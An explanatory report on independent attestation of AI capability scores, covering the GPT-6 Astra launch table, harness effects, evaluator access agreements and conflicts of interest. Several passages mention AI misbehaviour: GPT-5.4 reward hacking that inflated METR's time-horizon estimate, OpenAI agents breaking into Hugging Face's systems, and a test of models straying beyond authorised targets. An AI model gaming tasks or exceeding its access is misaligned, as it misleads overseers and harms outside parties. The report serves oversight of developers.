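# Independent attestation of AI capability evaluation results

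## What it means to attest a capability result

Companies that build AI models publish test scores for them, usually on the day of release. Customers, investors and governments use the scores to compare models and to judge what a new one can do. In most cases the company ran the tests itself, and outsiders can rarely see how. Older fields such as accounting and product testing address this problem through attestation, in which an independent body tests the product, or checks the maker's own tests, and signs a statement of what it found. For an AI model, the statement would be that the model's measured capability lies within a given range under given conditions. The independent body is the attester, and the company that built the model is the developer. Hardly anyone does all of this for AI yet, though several organisations do parts of it.

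### The Astra launch table

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The announcement included a table comparing Astra's scores with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and of models from Anthropic and Google. The post went up shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, disappeared, and became visible to most readers again around 5 p.m. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived snapshots of the page and found that five metrics had changed in between. Some of them later changed again. The last column below comes from a later copy of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

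| Figure | 3 Sept, 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Sol, internal version of ExploitBench (attacks on recent software flaws) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
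| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 looked about twice as large for some hours. Other changes went against Astra. The higher ExploitBench figure for Sol narrowed Astra's lead, and two Claude models gained between one and two points on a medical benchmark, according to IT之家's Chinese retelling of the Fortune story, *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026).

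An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact saved version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson added that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. This explanation is reasonable for small changes but much weaker for a hallucination rate that halves and then doubles again within about a day.

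OpenAI gave two reasons for the ExploitBench figure, and they support different numbers. It first told Fortune that 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that Sol's customers could not buy, which makes 5.5% more representative. The company later called 5.5% an artefact of a 300-turn limit that real customers would not face, in a footnote to a later, Chinese-language edition of its *GPT-6 Astra*, which makes 11.5% the better guide.

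None of this shows bad intent. IT之家 reports that Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes to scores are common before a release. He would like developers to state which test conditions changed whenever they change a score. Old scores also get reprinted. The software company Vellum published a coding score of 42.0% for Claude Fable 5 and credited it to OpenAI's table, but the later copy of that table lists 44.5%.

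### What a reader of the table cannot check

The first gap is in knowing which model was tested. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its API, and warns that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. On two benchmarks, the scores listed for Fable belong to Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. These disclosures are useful, but readers have to take them on trust and cannot detect a substitution that the developer did not disclose.

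The number of runs also matters, because picking the best one inflates a score without any change in the model. If single runs scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A note under the table reads "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. The table doesn't include the number of runs or margins of error. According to IT之家, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra omits even the number of items in the hallucination test.

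The software around a model can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and the nonprofit that built it, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested Astra twice. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results. In ARC Prize's standard software, which gives every model the same minimal interface, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning, at a cost of $26,098. In software that OpenAI designed, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. It still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's software with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's table lists Astra's 99.9% on the same row as Sol's 7.8%, but Sol earned its score in the standard software. Many news outlets, including Constantin's own, printed the two scores as a direct comparison.

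Finally, a reader cannot see what the developer left out. Many cells in the table hold only a dash. OpenAI explains some of these by saying that the Fable models refuse most of the questions in three science benchmarks. But if a developer runs a benchmark, dislikes the result and drops the row, the published table doesn't show that the benchmark was ever run.

### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. An *evaluation* is one test of a model under set conditions, whether or not it uses a benchmark.

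The *score* is the result, usually the percentage of tasks the model completed. It depends on the scoring rule, including how many attempts the model gets at each task. On SRE-Bench, a test of taking software apart without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks with one attempt at each and 99.2% with four, and both scores are correct.

The *harness* is the software around the model during a test, which supplies the prompts, tools, memory and retries. *Elicitation* is the effort that testers make to get a model's best performance, and the harness and the budget are both large parts of it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved its performance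 on simulated computer networks by up to 59%. Performance was still climbing at the top budget, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

A *confidence interval* is a range around a score that allows for chance. If the test were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

### Evaluation, verification, attestation, audit, certification

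People use these words loosely in AI, but the differences between them determine how much a statement is worth. Two sources help distinguish them. ISO/IEC 17000 is the international standard for the vocabulary of conformity assessment, which means checking products and organisations against requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers.

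Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, measuring how well Astra plays puzzle games is evaluation, while checking whether OpenAI's 99.9% figure is correct is verification. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The level of assurance depends on how much the auditor checked rather than took on trust.

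Attestation comes after the checking. ISO/IEC 17000 defines it as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that an object has been shown to meet specified requirements. A tester who publishes a score has evaluated a model, but to attest the result, the tester must also put its name to a claim about the score and answer for it. The standard allows manufacturers to attest their own products, which it calls a declaration, but here attestation always means a statement by an outsider. Certification is third-party attestation of a product, process, system or person, typically against a published standard. An attester can state that a model's score lies between 60% and 66% without judging whether that is good enough, whereas a certifier would need a pass mark, and there is no agreed pass mark for general AI capability.

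"Attestation" has a separate meaning in computer security. Brundage and colleagues define hardware attestation as a process in which a hardware component provides cryptographically signed evidence of its identity, configuration and operating state. This evidence can help an attester prove which model it tested, but it doesn't show how capable the model is.

The standard also sorts assessors by their relation to the product. The first party supplies the product, so here it is the developer. A second party has an interest in using it. Astra's launch post quotes several second parties, including the trading firm Jane Street, which reports good results on its own coding benchmarks. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest as a user. Rivals don't fit these categories well. OpenAI writes that it "independently evaluated" the Claude models on the medical benchmark, and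 it is independent of Anthropic, but it gains if Claude does poorly. An attester must also be free of that kind of interest, and of conflicts of interest over who pays it.

### Three ways to do the work

An attester can run its own test. It then chooses the tasks, harness and scoring, and needs little from the developer beyond access to the model. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, does this to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR uses one task suite, one scoring method and a small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch. When METR enlarged the suite and moved to new software, it announced the change and retested models, which is roughly what Chen asks of developers. Running the test also gives METR the complete transcripts. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI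 model, at first seemed to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes were reward hacking, meaning the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded.

Or the attester can repeat the developer's test, with the developer's harness and settings, to see whether the score is the same. ARC Prize's run of Astra in OpenAI's software comes close to this. (OpenAI's draft for journalists had 98.6%, according to Forlini, so the published 99.9% may be ARC Prize's figure.) In a clearer example, OSWorld 2.0, which presents a test of computer use, reproduced the Claude scores that appear in OpenAI's table. Repeating a test catches errors, lucky runs and made-up results, but it can't show that the conditions were sensible, because it copies them. Readers needed ARC Prize's standard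 run to judge the conditions, since the repeat alone would only have confirmed the 99.9%.

The third option is to check the developer's records without running any tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses a version of this for MLPerf, its benchmarks of computing speed. Companies run the tests themselves and submit their results with code and logs, which reviewers examine before publication. MLPerf measures hardware and software systems rather than the abilities of a model, but the same procedure would work for capability results. Brundage and colleagues list the records that an auditor of an AI developer might ask for, including prompts, test datasets, scoring rubrics, logs of model outputs, and accounts of how the company used its computing power. Such records offer the best chance of finding runs that the developer left out, since an unpublished run still uses computing time. The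 weakness of this option is that the developer supplies the records, so the attester has to establish that nothing is missing.

The three combine well, and an attester that can afford it should probably run a test of its own and read the records too.

Most of today's outside testing is of the first kind. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, lists external evaluations by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, Vals AI tests models on professional work such as law and finance, and Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index. Most third-party assessment,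 though, relies on public products and information. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

### Why a range, and why capability only

The FrontierMath row shows how a single number can overstate a test's precision. Nearly all the scores in it are whole multiples of 1/41, so the test probably had 41 scored problems, each worth about 2.4 percentage points. If so, Fable 5.1 solved 36 problems in one version of the table, 32 in the next and 34 in the one after. If the 41 problems are a sample of all problems of that difficulty, a 95% confidence interval around 36 out of 41 runs from roughly 75% to 95%, which includes all three published scores. The test is too small to distinguish between them, and a statement that gave the range would still have been correct after every one of OpenAI's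 edits.

The margin of error covers only chance variation. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was not due to chance, so a reader could not have anticipated it from a margin of error. Reasoning effort has a similar but smaller effect. On the Artificial Analysis index, Astra scores 43 at low effort and 57 at maximum. An attester therefore has to state the harness, effort and budget along with the range, which is meaningless without them.

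A capability range also does not settle whether a model is safe. In OpenAI's table, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time on ExploitGym, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, against 30.3% for Sol. On a related test of whether a model strays beyond its authorised target, Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none. The first test measures what a model can do and the second what it tends to do, and Astra was the more capable attacker but the less likely to stray. Safeguards also matter, since OpenAI ran ExploitGym without them and the version of Astra it released refuses to write such attacks. Brundage and colleagues argue that even good tests of a model cannot establish that a company is safe, because risk also comes from its security, its governance and its internal use of unreleased models.

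Capability statements can also overstate what a model can do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize itself notes that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove general intelligence, because closed puzzle worlds leave out most of the real world's complexity.

### The order of the work

The order of the steps matters because several are worthless if done late. First, someone has to choose the attester, pay it and secure its access to the model. Before any test, the attester registers its plan, as the sponsors of drug trials do, so that nobody can quietly drop an unwelcome result. For results to be comparable between developers, all of them must take the same test, as banks do in supervisors' stress tests. That requires a benchmark that measures the ability in question and that somebody maintains. Developers must not have access to the questions,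 and the attester needs proof that the model it tests is the one the developer sells. The attester then fixes the harness, effort and budget, runs the test or checks the developer's runs, and calculates the range. It then writes the statement, including the date or event that will end its validity. Supervision of the attester is the last step listed here, but a working system would need a supervisor in place before the first attester signs anything.

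## Choosing, paying and giving access to the attester

Someone has to choose the attester, pay it, give it access, and decide what it may publish and whether it will examine the next model. In AI, the developer makes most of these decisions about its own examiner. This creates a risk of capture, in which a neutral body's judgement shifts towards the interests of those it examines.

An attester can be captured without taking a bribe or reporting a false number. It makes many small choices, such as whether a crashed run counts as a failure, how long to keep improving the prompts, and how strongly to word a caveat. If it needs the developer's goodwill, it can favor the developer in all of them without noticing. For AI, this bias can push scores up or down. A developer wants a high score on a coding benchmark that customers read, but may prefer a low score on a hacking test, where a high one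 can oblige it to restrict or delay a release. Readers therefore can't correct for capture by lowering every score a little.

### Who chooses, and who pays

Developers usually invite outside experts to test their models, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes. The developer's choice of attester can skew the published result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose three attesters use different methods, and their results scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 points. A developer that knows which method tends to give the most favourable result, and hires that attester, will get a result about 3.4 points too favourable on average.

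The best evidence on what happens when the examined party both chooses and pays its examiner comes from pollution control. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the old rules, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that moved a random half or so of 473 plants to new rules. These plants were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then repeated the auditor's measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

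Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

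The researchers tested random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed or how well one would work alone. AI also differs in two ways. The law required the plants to have an audit, whereas an AI developer that dislikes its assigned attester can decline. And the plants cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them once it had accurate readings, but an accurate capability score doesn't change the model. Neither difference affects the first result, that auditors skew their readings in the client's favor when the client chooses and pays them. The re-checks should work at least as well in AI, since a second tester can run the same model on the same tasks.

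Credit ratings give separate evidence on payment. Rating agencies grade bonds by the risk that the borrower will default, and investors once paid for the grades. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between those dates to compare the two agencies' grades for nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, it graded bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

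This was not a randomised trial, and S&P may have been too strict before 1974 rather than too lenient afterwards. But a change in the economy would have moved Moody's grades too, and it is hard to think of another reason why the rise would follow the fees. S&P's grades rose even though it had a reputation to protect.

METR states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and capability evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. Those tokens are worth a lot. ARC Prize's run of Astra on a single benchmark cost about $26,000, so forty runs on that scale would cost over $1 million. METR's funding comes from donors, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

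Anthropic is working with Accenture and with Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought in 2026. According to Clubic, Anthropic asks its evaluators to be financially independent of it but pays Accenture directly for this first phase. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. Clubic adds that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. The evaluation fee is probably a minor source of pressure compared with their other business together, which would remain even if a neutral fund paid the fee.

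Smaller groups have neither a consultancy's other income nor METR's donors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

### What the attester may see

Developers can give an attester different levels of access. With black-box access, the attester sends prompts and reads the answers, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds some information about how the model produced an answer, such as its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) or the probabilities it gave to other possible words. White-box access includes the weights (the numbers set by training) and lets the attester observe the model's internal activity or train it further. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024)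 adds "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documents and the company's own test results.

Evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, all of which can make an evaluation less rigorous (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means. A developer can therefore get the result it wants without influencing the attester's judgement. For example, an attester given four days and a small token budget will honestly report a lower capability than it would have found in four weeks.

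For a capability statement, the attester needs the version on sale and a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. It also needs complete transcripts with the raw reasoning, or it will miss the kind of reward hacking that doubled METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4. Training the model further on sample tasks can help reveal whether it was underperforming. The attester needs the developer's test logs and records of computing time to find runs that the developer left out. Attesting most capability results doesn't require access to the weights or the architecture, which developers guard most closely.

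For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR obtained fuller access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including raw chains of thought.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

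### The embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, then signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an independent auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

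OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that tests AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

OpenAI had already run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports the pilot's terms. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model partway through training, and a dash means no term was reported.

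| Arrangement | Access | People and approval | Redaction and veto | Duration | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises | One researcher from each group, accompanied on site; some technical staff available | Broad public summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions independently | 21 July to 11 August | METR takes none; Redwood — |
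| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools on a par with risk teams; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Six METR staff; employees may share information as with a colleague | No veto; redaction in narrow categories fixed beforehand, which METR may criticise in public | — | METR takes none |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | — | OpenAI redacts confidential information | —; a second assessment awaits agreement | METR takes none |
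| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | Team of six; free discussion only with pre-approved employees | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Four months | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI pre-approves | No public results on internal-only models | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | — |
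| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | — | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings | — | — |

These agreements mostly concern whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice. None of them, as announced, requires the evaluators to attest a capability score, but they are the closest thing to a set of contract terms that a capability attester could copy or refuse.

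The two companies differ greatly. At Anthropic, METR's team can talk to employees roughly as colleagues do. At OpenAI, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR, whose story the station carried, that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

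Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases the developer also approves each member of the assessor's team. It is reasonable for a developer to refuse individuals on security grounds, but a general right of refusal also lets it exclude the researcher who found the most problems in the last assessment. A contract could limit refusals to security grounds and allow the attester to publish the number of refusals.

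METR's scope at OpenAI is also smaller than the one it asked for, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that thezvi quotes. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but the agreement covers one training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. A capability attester working under equivalent terms could choose the test conditions for a model that the developer had chosen, but could not ask about the other models.

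### Who controls publication

The terms at Anthropic were different shortly before the announcement. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed.

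Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. In the summer pilot, however, METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions independently, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

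Redaction is hard to police because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a reason for concern. For example, details of how a company trained a model may explain why the model does unusually well on a benchmark. Reuters saw a contract already in use that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the developer decides what is confidential, such a clause lets it block publication.

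Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless Apollo can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo calls this confirmation an "attestation", although it comes from the company under examination. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a useful protection because it lets readers know that OpenAI withheld confirmation.

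METR's *Frontier Risk Report* opens with a statement that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Other attesters could adopt this practice, so that readers who can't see the redacted text learn from the evaluator whether it matters. A capability attester could go further and agree with the developer beforehand that the range, the test conditions and the number of runs can't be redacted, since none of them reveals how the developer trained the model.

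### Whether the attester comes back

An attester with full editorial control may still soften its findings if it wants to be invited again. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and Redwood investigated. Reuters reports that the planned two-day visit became three visits totalling six days, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The two groups changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls when they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

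Few evaluators have admitted this pressure so openly. METR took no fee, so a ban on payment would not have removed the pressure. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided power dynamic and potential conflicts of interest.

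Anthropic's contracts with evaluators create the same pressure through tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Only METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. There is a sensible case for limiting access at first when an evaluator's security is unproven, but SecureBio is now assessing the company that will decide whether to promote it. A body other than the developer could make that decision, using published criteria for security and competence.

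Pressure on employees can also keep information from an attester. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an employee who saw this has less reason to tell an attester about a discarded test run.

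### AEF-1 and the September letter

Evaluators have tried to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and comes with a checklist. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early users. On 18 September 2026 the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 200 researchers had signed by October.

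The signatories want evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the company they examine, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. They want several organisations with different expertise to examine each company. Evaluators should be able to speak directly and freely to the board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to redactions within a time limit. Companies should not be able to sue or defund them for unwelcome conclusions. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do the same kind of work.

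METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to these terms, apart from the closed architecture. OpenAI's four agreements fall short on access. Accenture probably fails the condition on other business, because it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude-based services. The ban on contingent pay does not remove the pressure to give a clean report, because a client can still hire someone else the following year, as plants in Gujarat could with their auditors.

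Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1 as full of loopholes. He quotes a checklist question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. The question doesn't cover people who left the company last month, finished a consulting job for it, or are waiting for an offer from it. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".

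Judging by the wording he quotes, Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist. He is less convincing when he suggests that such an evaluator counts as independent under the standard as a whole. Section 2.4, which he also quotes, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and a job negotiation is plainly one. His link for the METR case leads to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have disclosed the talks even though no checklist item required it. Another of his cases is more troubling, because a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and according to Bak-Coleman the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention this.

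Another objection is that AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation to control the evaluator, but the quoted clause doesn't mention control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He concedes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, and that nothing public shows Anthropic controlling it. According to a report cited by thezvi, Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI, which considered buying it for over $5 billion but was turned down. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, that it can't address the incentive of future access, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

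The only response Bak-Coleman records came after the first part of his critique, when people involved in the forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. The employment loophole would be easy to close by asking about employment, consulting and job discussions with any AI developer over the past four years.

Better disclosure would not remove the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that interest, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. The volunteers were students playing for small sums, so the effect on professional evaluators may be smaller. The finding is still a reason to prefer recusal to disclosure when a conflict is serious.

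### Shared funders and a shared movement

Some critics think the whole field is too close to the AI companies, regardless of the terms of any one contract. Many evaluators, like many of Anthropic's founders and staff, came out of the AI safety movement, a community of people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who argue that METR is not really independent of Anthropic for this reason. METR answers that it takes no funding from the large AI companies.

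The writer Kevin Bass claims that Anthropic shares given away by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund foundations that support METR. Protos covers the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but says it has not evaluated whether the claim is true. Citing *Forbes*, it puts the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass names, says the shares did not literally go to it.

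If a foundation that is a major donor to METR holds Anthropic shares, that is a conflict of interest even if nobody gains personally, because the foundation can give away more money when Anthropic does well. The conflict would not show that anyone had changed a finding. METR could address most of this criticism by listing its large donors and their holdings in AI companies, and AEF-1 could require every evaluator to do the same.

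A shared outlook is harder to deal with, partly because nobody knows which way it biases a result. People who fear powerful AI might overstate what a model can do, while friends of a company might be reluctant to embarrass it. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a critical essay from inside the AI safety movement by someone who shares its concern about extinction, argues that evaluation work ended up helping AI corporations. Adding more safety nonprofits would not fix the shared outlook. An attestation system would need some attesters from elsewhere, such as university statisticians, testing laboratories and government institutes, and would need to publish the results when attesters disagree.

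### The remedies and what they cost

Re-checks look like the most useful single remedy, because they make a false result risky for the attester whoever hired it. If a second body repeats one test in ten, an attester gains from shading a result only when the benefit is more than a tenth of what it would lose if caught. If a re-check detects shading only half the time, because scores also vary by chance, that threshold falls to a twentieth. Repeating the tests adds about 10% to the cost of testing. The second body also needs the same access to the model, which is a bigger drawback because it doubles the number of outsiders the developer has to trust.

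Under a pooled levy, developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay attesters a fixed fee. This would break the direct financial link between a developer and its attester. If METR's $71 million were split equally among the six companies that signed the White House accord, each would pay about $12 million. That is a small sum for these companies, but a flat charge would burden a small developer, so the levy should probably rise with revenue or computing power. If the developers run the fund themselves, they can underfund attesters they dislike by setting the fee too low for thorough work.

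Random assignment stops developers from choosing a friendly attester, but it can also match attesters with tests outside their expertise. A group that specialises in biology can't easily test hacking. Attesters would have to be drawn from those qualified in each field, and some fields may have only two or three. Random assignment has also met political resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final Dodd–Frank Act ordered a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the system.

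Rotation limits how long an attester can depend on one developer, but it also discards what the attester has learned about the developer's systems. When the US General Accounting Office (2003) surveyed large accounting firms about mandatory rotation, most expected the first year's audit to cost over 20% more than later ones. Those firms had an interest in a high estimate, but AI attesters would face similar start-up work. Rotation also makes it harder to compare a developer's new model with its last one, because the attester changes along with the model. The attester could instead keep the same tests and harness and rotate only the people in charge, as American accounting rules require for lead audit partners every five years.

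That would be far less damaging than barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which Reuters says the companies have discussed. Such a bar would protect secrets, but it would leave each developer with its own attester and make results harder to compare. METR's solution at Anthropic is to isolate its team there from the rest of METR, which requires duplicating some staff.

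Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between a developer and its attester. American law requires auditors to wait one year before taking some senior finance jobs at companies they have audited. During a similar wait, attesters couldn't hire many of the people who best understand how developers run tests, and their own staff would have to give up offers of much higher pay. For people leaving a developer, a two-year ban on working on their former employer's models would be easier to accept than a ban on joining the attester at all. For people going the other way, the attester could pay part of their salary during the wait, though most nonprofits don't have the budget for that.

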